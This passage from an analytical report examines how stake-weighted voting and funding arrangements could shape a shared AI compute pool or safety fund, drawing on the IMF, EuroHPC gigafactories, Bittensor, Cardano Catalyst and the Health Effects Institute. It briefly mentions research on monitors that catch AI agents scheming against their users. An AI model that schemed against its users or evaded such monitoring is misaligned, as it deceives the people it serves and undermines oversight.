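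This is stronger evidence than a comparison of America's friends with other countries, because friendly countries may also have healthier economies. A temporary seat lasts only two years, and some regions fill theirs by rotation, so holding one depends less on a country's finances. But Japan, Germany and other large shareholders also care about the Council, and the study can't fully separate their influence from America's.

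Dreher and Jensen (2007) studied American influence more directly in *Independent Actor or Agent?*, using 206 agreements between the IMF and 38 governments. Closer allies of the United States got loans with fewer conditions, especially before elections. The United States had only about a sixth of the votes and couldn't have passed any of these loans alone, so its influence went well beyond its formal power to decide.

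This favouritism seems to have defeated the World Bank's purpose only sometimes. *The Costs of Favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, 2013) compared the Bank's own ratings of finished projects. Projects approved while a country was on the Security Council or the Bank's board were no more likely on average to get a bad rating, but they did worse when a Council member had a lot of short-term debt. Favouritism may have changed who got the money without usually wasting it, though the ratings can't show whether another country would have used it better.

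Favours could do more harm in an AI pool than in international lending. If State A's allies got extra machine hours, the main losers would be whoever was next in the queue. If they got easier safety tests, as favoured borrowers got easier loan conditions, a dangerous model might pass and could harm people in every country.

### Counting both money and members

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, tries to stop either its donors or its recipients from dominating. When it took its present form in 1994, donors wanted votes that reflected their contributions, while developing countries wanted equal votes. They agreed that if the Facility's council can't reach a consensus, a proposal needs the support of both 60% of the member countries and countries that have given 60% of the money.

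In the four-state pool, the first condition would require three of the four states. Any three states pay at least 60% of the cost, since B, C and D together pay 60% and any three that include A pay more. The second condition would therefore have no effect, and A would have no more power than D despite paying four times as much. In a body this small, raising the threshold for money by one percentage point, to 61%, would mean that nothing could pass without A. A's vote would then change the result in half of the possible combinations of the other states' votes, while B, C and D could each do so in only a quarter.

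The Facility has well over a hundred members, and no donor has given 40% of the money, so no country can block a proposal alone. In MacAskill's project, the United States would pay more than half the cost, so it would have a veto under the same rule. It would still need votes from five of the other eight founders to pass anything, the same number that his plan requires for major decisions.

This rule is good at stopping a large payer from taking over, but it doesn't ensure that the two sides will agree. The council nearly always decides by consensus, so the rule matters mainly because everyone knows what would happen in a vote. This works well enough for grants, which can usually wait until the next meeting. A decision to shut down a dangerous model might not be able to wait, so the founders would need to specify who could act while the members were still arguing.

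### When votes are equal, donors choose where their money goes

A body can keep its largest contributors from dominating it by giving every member one vote. But those contributors may then earmark their money, which means giving it only for purposes they choose, instead of letting the body decide how to spend it.

In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), the political scientist Erin Graham describes how donors gained more say over spending at the United Nations. Under the UN's original system, each country paid a required contribution and had one vote in the General Assembly, which set the budget. Later programmes relied on voluntary contributions, and from the 1960s looser rules let donors decide what their contributions were for. Few people expected the looser rules to change much. By the early 2020s, earmarked money made up more than half of the UN system's income.

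Every member still had a vote, but members voted on a shrinking part of the work as donors increasingly made separate agreements with UN staff about what to fund. The World Health Organization has the same problem. Required contributions provided less than a fifth of its budget by the early 2020s, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. In 2022 its members agreed to raise required contributions gradually to half of the core budget.

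Graham's account suggests that earmarking was a habit that grew after the rules allowed it, more than a planned escape from equal voting. Giving donors more votes might reduce earmarking, but it doesn't prevent it. The World Bank weights votes by shares, yet governments still give it billions of dollars through trust funds with their own purposes. They may want credit at home for a particular project, or doubt that the organisation will spend the money well.

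CERN, whose members also have equal votes, limits the problem by requiring its members to fund a common programme. Without such a requirement, members of a compute pool could earmark money for their own projects, as UN donors do. Suppose the four states adopt equal votes and each puts €500 million into a common budget. A, B and C then spend the rest of their money on machines reserved for their own projects. The four states would have an equal say over only €2 billion of the €5 billion. State A would have sole control of €1.5 billion of machines, and D might have no right even to ask what A was training on them.

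## Pools of AI compute that already weight votes by stake

At least two pools of AI compute have voting by stake in their rules. The rules for the EU's AI gigafactories use it for a narrow set of decisions among governments, but no gigafactory exists yet, so the rules show only how such votes are meant to work. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, uses voting by stake to decide how much each of them gets. It has been running for years and has already had a bitter dispute over who controls it.

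### Who pays for a gigafactory and who gets the hours

A private consortium will build and run each gigafactory. Under rules the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, the EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states that support the site must together pay at least as much. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs.

For its first call, EuroHPC chose to promise in advance to buy time on the machines, as Open Future explains, rather than have governments put money into the equipment and own part of it. Governments will therefore be large guaranteed customers. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase, or about €143 million per site if seven sites shared it equally. If the states matched that, the total per site would equal only 6–7% of the €4–5 billion cost of a full site. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term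 budget.

Nobody votes on how many hours each government gets, because the regulation makes hours proportional to money. Suppose a site's computing equipment costs €2 billion, the EU pays its full 17%, and states X, Y and Z match it with 60%, 30% and 10% of the national money:

| | Pays towards the equipment | Share of machine time | Votes on the site's public governance body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €340 million | 17% | 50 |
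| State X | €204 million | 10.2% | 30 |
| State Y | €102 million | 5.1% | 15 |
| State Z | €34 million | 1.7% | 5 |
| Consortium | €1,320 million | 66% | None |

### Why two of the three states never matter

The table shows votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board, which has one representative from the European Commission, acting for the EU, and one from each participating country, including a few outside the EU, such as Norway. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gives the EU half the votes on every decision, which it must cast as a block. The 2026 amendment did not change this. The EU keeps its half even if the participating countries pay several times as much as it does.

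For decisions about a site's public governance body, the states divide the other half of the votes in proportion to their commitments to that site. These decisions need at least 75% of all votes, counting absent members' votes in the total.

The EU and X have 80 votes between them, enough to pass a decision. The EU, Y and Z have only 70, and the three states without the EU have 50, so no decision passes without both the EU and X. Y and Z never affect the result, although they pay 40% of the national money.

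The 75% rule sounds demanding, but the EU supplies 50 points of it. If $m$ is the fraction of the national money that comes from states voting yes, and the EU also votes yes, a decision passes when

$$50 + 50m \geq 75, \quad \text{or} \quad m \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If one state commits more than half of the national money, no other state's vote affects the outcome, so a small extra payment can greatly increase a state's power. Suppose three states commit €48 million, €42 million and €10 million. The EU can pass a decision with the support of any two, so all three have equal power. If the first state adds €5 million, it has 50.5% of the national money and the other two lose all their power.

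Small payers do better under the rule when no state pays more than half. If the EU joined the imaginary four-state pool on these terms, A, B, C and D would have 20, 15, 10 and 5 votes. The EU could pass a decision with A and any other state, or with B and C against A's wishes. A would lose the veto it has when the four states need 75% among themselves.

The board counts absent members' votes in the total, so the EU, Y and Z can't decide without X when it misses a meeting. They could if the board counted only the votes of those present. The rule protects absent members, but it also lets X hold up a decision by not attending.

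Many sites may have only one state paying. According to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a state commits money to a gigafactory on its own territory and can choose whether to support others. A single paying state would have all 50 of the states' votes, so it and the EU would each have a veto, however much the state paid.

Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported in October that Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million to the first phase but had no agreement on the gigafactory. If they backed one site and paid unequal amounts, the state that paid less would have no power over these decisions. If they paid equal amounts, the EU could pass a decision with the support of either state.

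### Where money buys no votes

Among decisions about gigafactories, the board votes by money on one item only. For the others, and for EuroHPC's general administration, it counts the states' half differently:

| Decision | How the states' half is counted | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's administrative budget, new members, executive director | Equally | The EU and at least half of the states' votes |
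| Gigafactory strategy, choice of sites, terms for using the EU's hours, framework contracts for chips | By number of EU countries and by population | The EU and 55% of EU countries, with 65% of their people |
| A site's public governance body | By money committed to that site | 75% of all votes |

All 27 EU countries were on EuroHPC's original list of members, so choosing a site requires the support of the EU and at least 15 of those countries. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so together they could block a choice. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), only 18 countries have joined the scheme to buy machine time. Up to nine EU countries can therefore help choose the sites without paying for machine time.

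Money still matters before the vote, because the board can't choose a site unless the host state has promised its share of the cost, and the EU pays no more than the states do. A poor country may therefore have all the votes on strategy that its population allows but never be able to propose a site.

This arrangement answers the worry that large payers would decide everything fairly well. X can't use its money to choose where the next gigafactory goes or to take Z's hours. If X and the EU approved a change that Z opposed, Z would still be entitled to 1.7% of the machine time. But Z would have a grievance if the change made those hours less useful, for example if a site meant for training models came to be used mostly for running chatbots.

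### The consortium runs the site

The public governance body includes the Commission and the states that pay for the site. The consortium needs the body's approval for agreements to give access to non-EU organisations that might raise security concerns, for major changes to the site's ownership or finances, and for a significant change in its strategic purpose. The regulation leaves the body's composition and working methods to a separate hosting agreement for each site. States might therefore vote by money on EuroHPC's board and by another rule in this body.

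The consortium makes everyday decisions and has about two thirds of the machine time to sell. The call for bids lets large global technology companies be "anchor customers", who can keep control of the capacity they buy and whose services may be exempt from the site's conditions on European sovereignty. Open Future points out that the customers large enough to make a site profitable will probably include the companies whose dominance in Europe the project is meant to reduce.

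An American cloud company could therefore become a gigafactory's most important user without holding any votes. The consortium would have good reason to accommodate it, since losing it might leave half the machines idle. Bidders must explain how they would find a wider range of customers over time, and the public body can refuse some agreements with non-EU organisations. But to find out who influences a site, a state should probably look at its sales contracts before its voting rules.

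The hosting agreement provides some checks that treaty bodies often lack. The site's host must send EuroHPC's board an annual audit report, with data on how people used the EU's hours. If a company that supplies the chips also belongs to the consortium, the agreement must include extra safeguards against conflicts of interest. The EU's Court of Justice can hear disputes under the agreement, so EuroHPC can challenge the consortium there, but it's unclear whether Z has a way to challenge X.

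### No sites yet

EuroHPC opened its AI Gigafactories call on 30 July 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), with bids due on 12 November. In October, after no bids had arrived, the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last moment, so the lack of bids was weak evidence that nobody was interested.

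The call has two parts, called lots, which now have different deadlines. Lot 1 closes on 4 February 2027, to give states time to finish their budgets and submit their financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Lot 2, which includes the Spanish bid, closes on 30 December 2026. El Derecho reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and that construction should begin the same year.

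Under the regulation, states must make their commitments before a call opens, so it is a little surprising that some were still working on them in November. The amounts they commit also determine their votes, so nobody can say which states will have power over which sites until those amounts are final.

EuroHPC has used the same 75% rule for its supercomputers since 2021. At a gigafactory, though, contributions in kind earn no votes. The board must try to reach a consensus before it votes, so a state without voting power may still win concessions if the other members dislike outvoting it.

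### How Bittensor scores AI work

Bittensor has a token called TAO and is divided into "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering questions or training a model. "Miners" do the work, and "validators" test it and score each miner. Validators vote with the TAO they have staked (locked up in the network) and the TAO other holders have delegated to them.

Every 360 blocks, or a little over an hour, the network combines the scores and pays out new tokens. Until February 2025, miners got 41% of a subnet's payout, validators and their delegators 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

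The network doesn't simply average the scores, because a validator could then give its own miner a perfect mark and collect the money. It sets a ceiling for each miner: the highest score that validators with at least half the stake would support. If $W_{ij}$ is validator *i*'s score for miner *j*, $S_i$ is the validator's stake and $\bar{W}_j$ is the ceiling, miner *j*'s total is

$$R_j = \sum_i S_i \times \min(W_{ij}, \bar{W}_j)$$

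Each miner's share of the payout is its total divided by the sum of all the miners' totals.

Suppose one validator has 60% of the stake and two others have 30% and 10%. The largest validator prefers miner Q, and the other two prefer miner P:

| | Miner P | Miner Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the validator with 60% of the stake | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score from each of the other two | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ceiling | 0.2 | 0.8 |
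| Share of the payout without a ceiling | 44% | 56% |
| Share of the payout with the ceiling | 26% | 74% |

The ceiling removes most of the two smaller validators' support for P, because together they hold only 40% of the stake. It leaves the largest validator's score for Q unchanged, so if that validator owned Q, the rule meant to stop cheating would increase its gains. The ceiling protects a subnet when dishonest validators hold less than half the stake, but it makes the harm worse when a dishonest validator holds more than half.

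The two smaller validators also lose money by disagreeing, because validators earn most when they back miners whom the validators holding the rest of the stake also support. If the scores in the example stayed the same for long enough, the validator with 30% of the stake would earn only 16–22% of the validators' payout, depending on how heavily the subnet penalises disagreement. It would earn 30% if all three gave the same scores. A small validator therefore has reason to copy a larger one's scores, both to avoid this loss and to save the time and computing power needed to test miners' work.

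### Who holds the stake and who gets paid

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed daily records for about 121,600 wallets in all 64 subnets then active. They work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they aren't disinterested. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a majority.

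These figures make control look more concentrated than it is. Most wallets belong to miners, who need very little stake to do their work, so the top 1% of wallets would hold a large share even if many validators had fairly equal stakes. The paper's median concentration index is 0.089, about what eleven equal holders would have and well below the figure for the median DAO's delegates. Among validators alone, it is 0.06. One wallet held almost all the stake in some subnets, but in the typical subnet several large validators had to agree to form a majority. One person may own more than one wallet.

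Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, perhaps because stake spreads out with time or because subnets run by one dominant holder are less likely to grow or survive.

Lui and Sun also compared how closely each wallet's rewards followed its stake and its performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in perfect proportion, and 0 that they were unrelated:

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
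|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45–0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 | About 0 |

Researchers who studied Bittensor conclude that it rewards wealth much more than quality. Validators' rewards are strongly linked to stake by design, since the formula pays them by stake. Their "performance" score also measures how closely they agree with the stake-weighted median. A validator with most of the stake sets that median, so it scores well by definition.

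The result for miners is more surprising, because a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its pay. Validators might be favouring miners with large stakes, perhaps because the same people own both. But miners earn TAO, and those who earn a lot may leave it staked, so high rewards could be producing the large stakes. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Miners' performance scores also come from validators, so the study has no independent measure of the quality of the AI work.

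An AI pool that let members score each other's models would have the same difficulty. If State A had most of the votes and gave its own laboratory's safety tests top scores, the official record would list that laboratory as excellent. The pool would need some tests that no member could score, such as questions with known answers.

Lui and Sun suggest counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets fall below. In their data, a majority would then have required about 20% of wallets instead of 1–2%. They calculated this from existing wallets, but a large holder could respond by splitting its stake among many new ones.

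### From a vote to a market

Their data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides money among subnets. Until then, the 64 validators with the most stake decided the division by a stake-weighted vote. In *State of Bittensor*, Gaspar writes that a far smaller group directed the money in practice. Gaspar is a strategist at the cryptocurrency firm FalconX, owns a firm that supplies data on Bittensor, and discloses that he would benefit from more interest in the network.

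Since the change, each subnet has had its own token, which people get by staking TAO in that subnet. At first, subnets with higher token prices received more new TAO. In November 2025, the network began basing each subnet's share on how much TAO people were adding to it or taking out, averaged over about three months. Within a subnet, validators still score the miners.

This partly answers Buterin's objection that token voters can avoid the consequences of a bad decision. Someone who backs a poor subnet loses money when its token falls. Under the old system, a validator who voted to send money to a poor subnet might have lost very little. But larger holders still have more influence, and most holders don't take part. In May 2026 only 21% of all TAO was staked in particular subnets. Another 50% was in a general pool, where holders avoid the risk of choosing a subnet. In more than a third of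 subnets, 20 holders accounted for most of a week's trading.

Subnets also attracted money in ways that had little to do with AI. Some used their revenue to buy their own tokens, because the purchases counted as money coming in. Others stopped paying miners, because miners tend to sell the tokens they earn. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for miners. Gaspar wonders how those miners were paid at all. If a compute pool gave more hours to whichever laboratory attracted the most outside money, its members would probably put similar effort into looking popular.

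### Covenant AI walks out

On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI, which ran three of Bittensor's leading subnets, announced that it was leaving. It had recently coordinated more than 70 independent contributors to train Covenant-72B, the largest language model yet trained in this decentralised way. Unchained reports that TAO had risen by 90% in March, largely because of that success.

Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said it was a "lie" that nobody controlled Bittensor. Three people, known as the triumvirate, managed the shared account that approves changes to the network's software. Dare claimed that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, effectively controlled the triumvirate and made changes whenever he wanted. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets, removing Covenant's power to moderate its own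 community channels, and selling large amounts of tokens to pressure Covenant.

TAO fell by 15% within two hours. Covenant sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices dropped by as much as 40% almost at once. Other stakers in its subnets bore much of that loss, although they had no part in the quarrel. The right to leave helps protect a member who feels mistreated, but a large member can hurt smaller ones by leaving.

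In his first public replies, Steeves wrote that the affair would lead to subnets that run without anyone in charge, and proposed a new way to decide who owns a subnet. He didn't address the accusations. Gaspar says Steeves later dispelled many of them, but doesn't say which. Gaspar also says Steeves accused Dare of using Covenant's success to raise money for a new venture. Steeves and Dare each had something to gain from their own version of events.

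On the day Covenant left, an anonymous website called Tao Papers published what it said were internal documents and blockchain records. It claimed that Steeves's own systems had proposed, first signed and carried out 38 of the 41 software upgrades between 2023 and 2026, and that the other two signers had approved them within minutes and without public discussion. If this is right, outsiders could see no sign that the other signers were checking his upgrades. The quick approvals don't prove that Steeves controlled them, because they could have agreed with him in private beforehand.

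### Votes or keys?

The dispute was mostly about administrative control. Dare's main complaints were about who could change the software, stop a subnet's payments and run its chat channels, and none of these powers depended on how many tokens Steeves could vote with. Only the complaint about token sales concerned the size of anyone's holdings, and it was about selling tokens rather than voting with them.

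A study of stake could therefore have missed the problem. Lui and Sun collected more than 6.6 million records of who held what, but they don't show who signed the upgrades. Three people could have controlled Bittensor's software even if all stakes had been equal. In the four-state pool, A might accept 25% of the votes and lose very little control if its engineers held the passwords that turn the machines on and off.

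Control of the software and control of the stake can also reinforce each other. The software's developers can change how it counts stakes, and members who hold most of the stake may be able to choose the developers. A pool's founders would therefore be wise to decide who can suspend a member's access, and to require a second member to approve any suspension, before they argue about a few percentage points of votes.

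In February 2026, two months before Covenant left, Steeves presented a plan to replace the triumvirate with a rotating group of leading subnet operators and validators, backed by token holders. The plan's stated goal was fully decentralised governance by the end of 2026.

After the walkout, he proposed requiring a subnet's owners to lock up their tokens to keep control of it. Investors would see well in advance that an owner was preparing to sell, and could put their own locked tokens behind another team. Gaspar warns that owners might get around the lock by privately selling their claim to the tokens. The person running the subnet would then no longer lose anything if it failed. Network participants were still considering the proposal in May.

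Both reforms would make stake more important. While three signers control upgrades, someone who buys a large amount of TAO may gain little say over Bittensor's software. If token holders chose the people who approve upgrades, that buyer could help decide who runs the network, and the concentration that Lui and Sun measured would matter much more than it did when Covenant left.

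## Would a safety fund be captured more easily than a compute pool?

Everyone who pays into a compute pool wants the machines to work. If State A lets one of its companies overcharge the four-state pool for electricity, A also gets less computing for its money. But some of a safety fund's research may examine the products of a company that pays into it, and that company could gain most if the fund doesn't pay for those studies.

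When a compute pool wastes money, a member's share of the loss usually rises with its stake. In a safety fund, a larger stake mainly brings more votes, because most of the harm when a study isn't done falls on the public, as it does when a developer votes against a safety delay. If the company whose model would have been studied bears 2% of that harm, doubling its payment to the fund would get it more votes but leave its share of the harm at 2%.

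The difference is smaller when a pool decides whether to release a model, since outsiders bear most of that risk too. AI companies also want a good deal of safety research, because their engineers can use better tests and a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all of them. Each might even gladly pay for a study of a rival's model. Under voting by stake, the companies' votes on such a study could cancel out, but they could vote together against a study that cast doubt on all their models.

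Interference is also harder to detect in a fund than in a compute pool. Members of a pool soon notice when machines stop working, but a fund rejects most applicants even when nobody interferes. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, received more than 800 applications in its first round and chose 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If a contributor had secretly blocked one of the rejected applications, an outsider would have had little chance of finding out.

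On the other hand, a fund can manage without a large payer more easily than a pool can. If State A left the four-state pool, the other three probably couldn't afford to build it. A fund that lost 40% of its money could still pay for about 60% of its projects, so it has less need to offer votes in return for money.

### Who pays and who decides in 2026

Several AI companies pay into two shared safety funds, the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. Neither fund's published rules include voting by stake.

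The AI Safety Fund is the smaller of the two, with about $12 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it at first. The fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biological risks, said that the fund was independent of its funders and that researchers who criticised them could still win grants.

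Proposals were due by January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, began managing the fund directly. The researchers had therefore applied to an outside administrator, but the companies' own association awarded the grants. In December it named 11 winners from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers.

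A board of company representatives oversees the Frontier Model Forum, which manages the fund. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one representative each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four of the six work in policy or public affairs. Amazon and Meta have seats although the report doesn't list them among the fund's supporters, while the philanthropic supporters have no seats. Influence over the Forum therefore depends on membership and has little to do with how much anyone paid into the fund.

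This arrangement makes capture easier, but the grants don't look like those of companies trying to avoid scrutiny. One winner, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. An earlier grant paid for a 322-question test of whether AI models can help people solve practical problems in virus research. Both projects could embarrass the companies that paid for them. But we can't tell from a list of winners whether the fund rejected a proposal that could have embarrassed them more, or why.

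The Alignment Project has £27 million from 16 backers, including governments, charities and four AI or cloud companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs it. In the first round, the institute's staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed.

The companies' money still gives them some say. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and funders can remove applicants who fail background checks. Funders may also set their own terms for the grants they pay for, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

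OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money doesn't influence how the project selects grants and pays for more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. This is fairly believable because OpenAI joined after the first round had begun. The claim would be harder to judge in a later round if OpenAI used its right to score proposals from the start.

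Letting each funder choose where its own money goes may be safer than letting funders vote by stake. Suppose one company provides €51 million of a €100 million fund and dislikes a study of its model. If the fund decides by a majority of stake, the company can stop it from paying for the study. If funders choose separately, the company can withhold only its own €51 million, and another funder can still pay for the study. Such earmarking weakened equal voting at the UN, but in a safety fund it could protect unpopular research if at least one other funder wants it.

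Advisers, like companies, can have conflicts of interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among the advisers who guide the project's research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and a non-profit he founded won one of the first grants. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because advising on the focus is different from choosing who gets grants. But informal influence can matter, as it seemed to when countries on the World Bank's board received larger loans.

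Funders can also influence a fund by not paying again. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute planned to open another round that summer. Applications are now closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute gives no reason, and it expects to offer other academic grants. Still, researchers who hope for a second grant have some reason to avoid annoying potential funders, even if the first selection was fair.

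### What happened when token holders chose the grants

Cardano's Project Catalyst is the closest real example of a fund that chooses grants by stake. Holders of Cardano's token, ADA, vote to approve proposals, and each approval counts for the holder's whole stake. Catalyst ranks the proposals by total support and funds them in that order until the money runs out.

Zhang and colleagues report that in one recent round, people submitted more than 1,600 proposals and about 12% received money. Only about 7,050 of the 61,092 registered addresses voted. The median stake was 3,604 ADA, and the largest was about 182 million ADA, roughly 50,000 times as much.

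Few voters could read more than a small part of the 1,600 proposals, so even the leading proposal in each category was approved by only 10–21% of the stake that voted. Around 7% was enough to win a grant, and the paper's figures imply that the largest holder alone had roughly 7% of the voting stake.

A simple model shows why one holder can matter so much. Let $h$ be the large holder's share of the votes, and suppose that each small holder approves $m$ of the $P$ proposals, with their choices spread evenly. The average proposal then gets this much support from small holders:

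$$(1-h) \times \frac{m}{P}$$

If the large holder has 7% of the votes and each small holder approves 20 of 1,600 proposals, the average proposal gets about 1.2% of the vote from the small holders. The large holder can lift any proposal to about 8%. It doesn't have to divide its votes among proposals, so it could do this for enough of them to use up the whole budget. If people submitted twice as many proposals, the small holders' average support would halve, but the large holder would still add 7% to each of its favourites.

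A panel can avoid this by dividing the reading among many reviewers. In another of the UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel then picked 20. The reviewers' influence did not depend on their wealth.

Real voters don't spread their support evenly, which limits what a large holder can do. Zhang and colleagues' own research won funding with 92% of its votes from a single holder, but three other proposals that holder backed failed because the money had run out. Another project won with more than 500 million ADA in support, although the largest holder didn't vote for it. A large holder could therefore get a project funded when it had little other support, but couldn't block a very popular one.

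Under Catalyst's rule, a company that feared a safety study would find it harder to block the study than to rescue a proposal it favoured. Votes can't lower a proposal's total, so the company would have to lift enough other proposals above the study to use up the money. That might work against a study from a little-known university, but probably not against one with wide support. If the fund held a separate yes-or-no vote on each proposal, the company could vote against the study directly.

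Raising the share of votes a proposal needs wouldn't help much. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, voting power matched stake more closely when a proposal needed around half the votes, and Catalyst's low threshold widened the gap between the two. But if Catalyst had required half the votes, it would have funded nothing, because no proposal came close. A fund could instead ask each voter to judge a small batch of proposals, so that every proposal got some attention.

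This is evidence that a large holder can control who gets a grant, but it doesn't show capture. For example, the holder who gave Zhang and colleagues 92% of their votes helped pay for research on whether large holders have too much power.

### Taking industry's money without letting it choose

The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, has taken money from carmakers for more than 45 years without letting them pick the studies. In 1977 a change to the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each side used research to defend its position. They launched the institute in 1980 to produce results both could accept.

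Greenbaum (2022), the institute's president at the time, describes the safeguards in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. Sponsors advise on research priorities but have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing the studies.

| Decision | Who makes it | What sponsors do |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the board | The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on them | Approve jointly |
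| Research priorities | The Research Committee draws up a five-year plan | Give advice |
| Members of the committees | The board | Nothing |
| Which studies to fund | An outside panel reviews them, the Research Committee recommends some, and the board makes a final check | Nothing |
| Whether the results are sound | A separate Review Committee | Nothing |
| What to publish | The institute publishes all results, with the reviewers' comments | Nothing |

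Under the Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest rules, employees of sponsors may sit on some advisory committees, but those committees can't select, oversee or review studies. The institute also takes no position on policy, partly to avoid accusations that it is defending a view it has already taken.

Separating votes from money has recently become more important because the balance between the two main funders has shifted. According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025), the EPA gave $4.3 million to the air pollution programme in the year to June 2024, and industry gave $5.3 million. The next year the EPA's grant fell to $2.2 million, while industry's contribution hardly changed. If the two had voted by stake, industry's share of the votes would have risen from 55% to 70%.

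The EPA also paid $5.1 million for energy research in the second year. If that money had earned votes too, industry would have had 42% of the votes. A fund that allotted votes by stake would therefore have to decide which payments earn votes, and that choice could give either side a majority.

The EPA's cut gave industry no extra formal say over which studies the institute funds. But the main programme now relies more on industry's money, and managers may worry about upsetting the sponsor they most depend on. The rules can't remove that worry, though an independent committee is less likely to act on it than the staff who have to raise the money.

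The institute has published findings that carmakers probably disliked. In 2025 one of its studies found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes. In 2000 it published a reanalysis, requested by the EPA, industry and Congress, that largely confirmed the link two large American studies had found between air pollution and earlier death. These findings are better evidence of independence than the institute's rules, which we know mostly from its own descriptions. But nobody can tell how many awkward questions its sponsors steered it away from when advising on priorities.

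An AI fund could copy most of these safeguards, but it might have more trouble getting companies to cooperate. The law required American carmakers to test their emissions, so they had a good reason to pay for research that regulators would trust. The EPA was also a large funder from the start, whereas no government is listed among the AI Safety Fund's supporters.

AI companies also control access to what researchers need to study, which carmakers didn't. A scientist can buy a car or measure the air beside a road without asking the manufacturer, but needs the developer's help to test an unreleased AI model or one with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers often struggle to do work that depends on access to frontier models. A company could therefore accept an independent panel's choice of study and then refuse to provide the model. A safety fund would need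 companies to promise access as well as money, preferably before anyone knew which studies the panel would choose.

### When rivals decide together

Rival companies that vote together also take a legal risk, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

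A lawsuit doesn't show that anyone broke the law, and public statements are fairly weak evidence of a secret deal. A formal vote would be much stronger evidence of an agreement. If the same companies had voted in a compute pool to delay a new model, the subscribers could have cited the result and each company's vote. The companies could argue that the delay made people safer, but that might take years in court.

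Paying for research together usually carries less legal risk. American courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. But rivals can use joint research to delay new technology. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used an agreement on shared research and patents to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. AI companies that voted together to reject safety studies could face a similar accusation.

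Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks before the subscribers sued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust risk gives companies their own reason to let an independent panel choose the grants, because if the panel rejects a study, the companies haven't agreed on anything. They would still need to be careful about setting priorities together, since jointly deciding never to study a subject could look much like jointly rejecting every proposal on it. The problem mainly affects funds and pools in which companies vote, because governments voting in a treaty body face much less antitrust risk.

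## Which limits on large holders work, and when

Founders who must give votes to a large contributor in return for its money can still limit the power of those votes. Most of these limits depend on knowing who each voter is.

### Square-root votes

One popular limit gives each holder votes equal to the square root of its stake. A holder with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes and a holder with 100 tokens gets 10, so a hundred times the stake brings only ten times the votes. This is a form of quadratic voting, so called because doubling your votes takes four times the tokens.

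The trouble is that anyone can open more accounts on most blockchains. A holder who splits $w$ tokens equally among $n$ accounts gets

$$n \times \sqrt{\frac{w}{n}} = \sqrt{nw}$$

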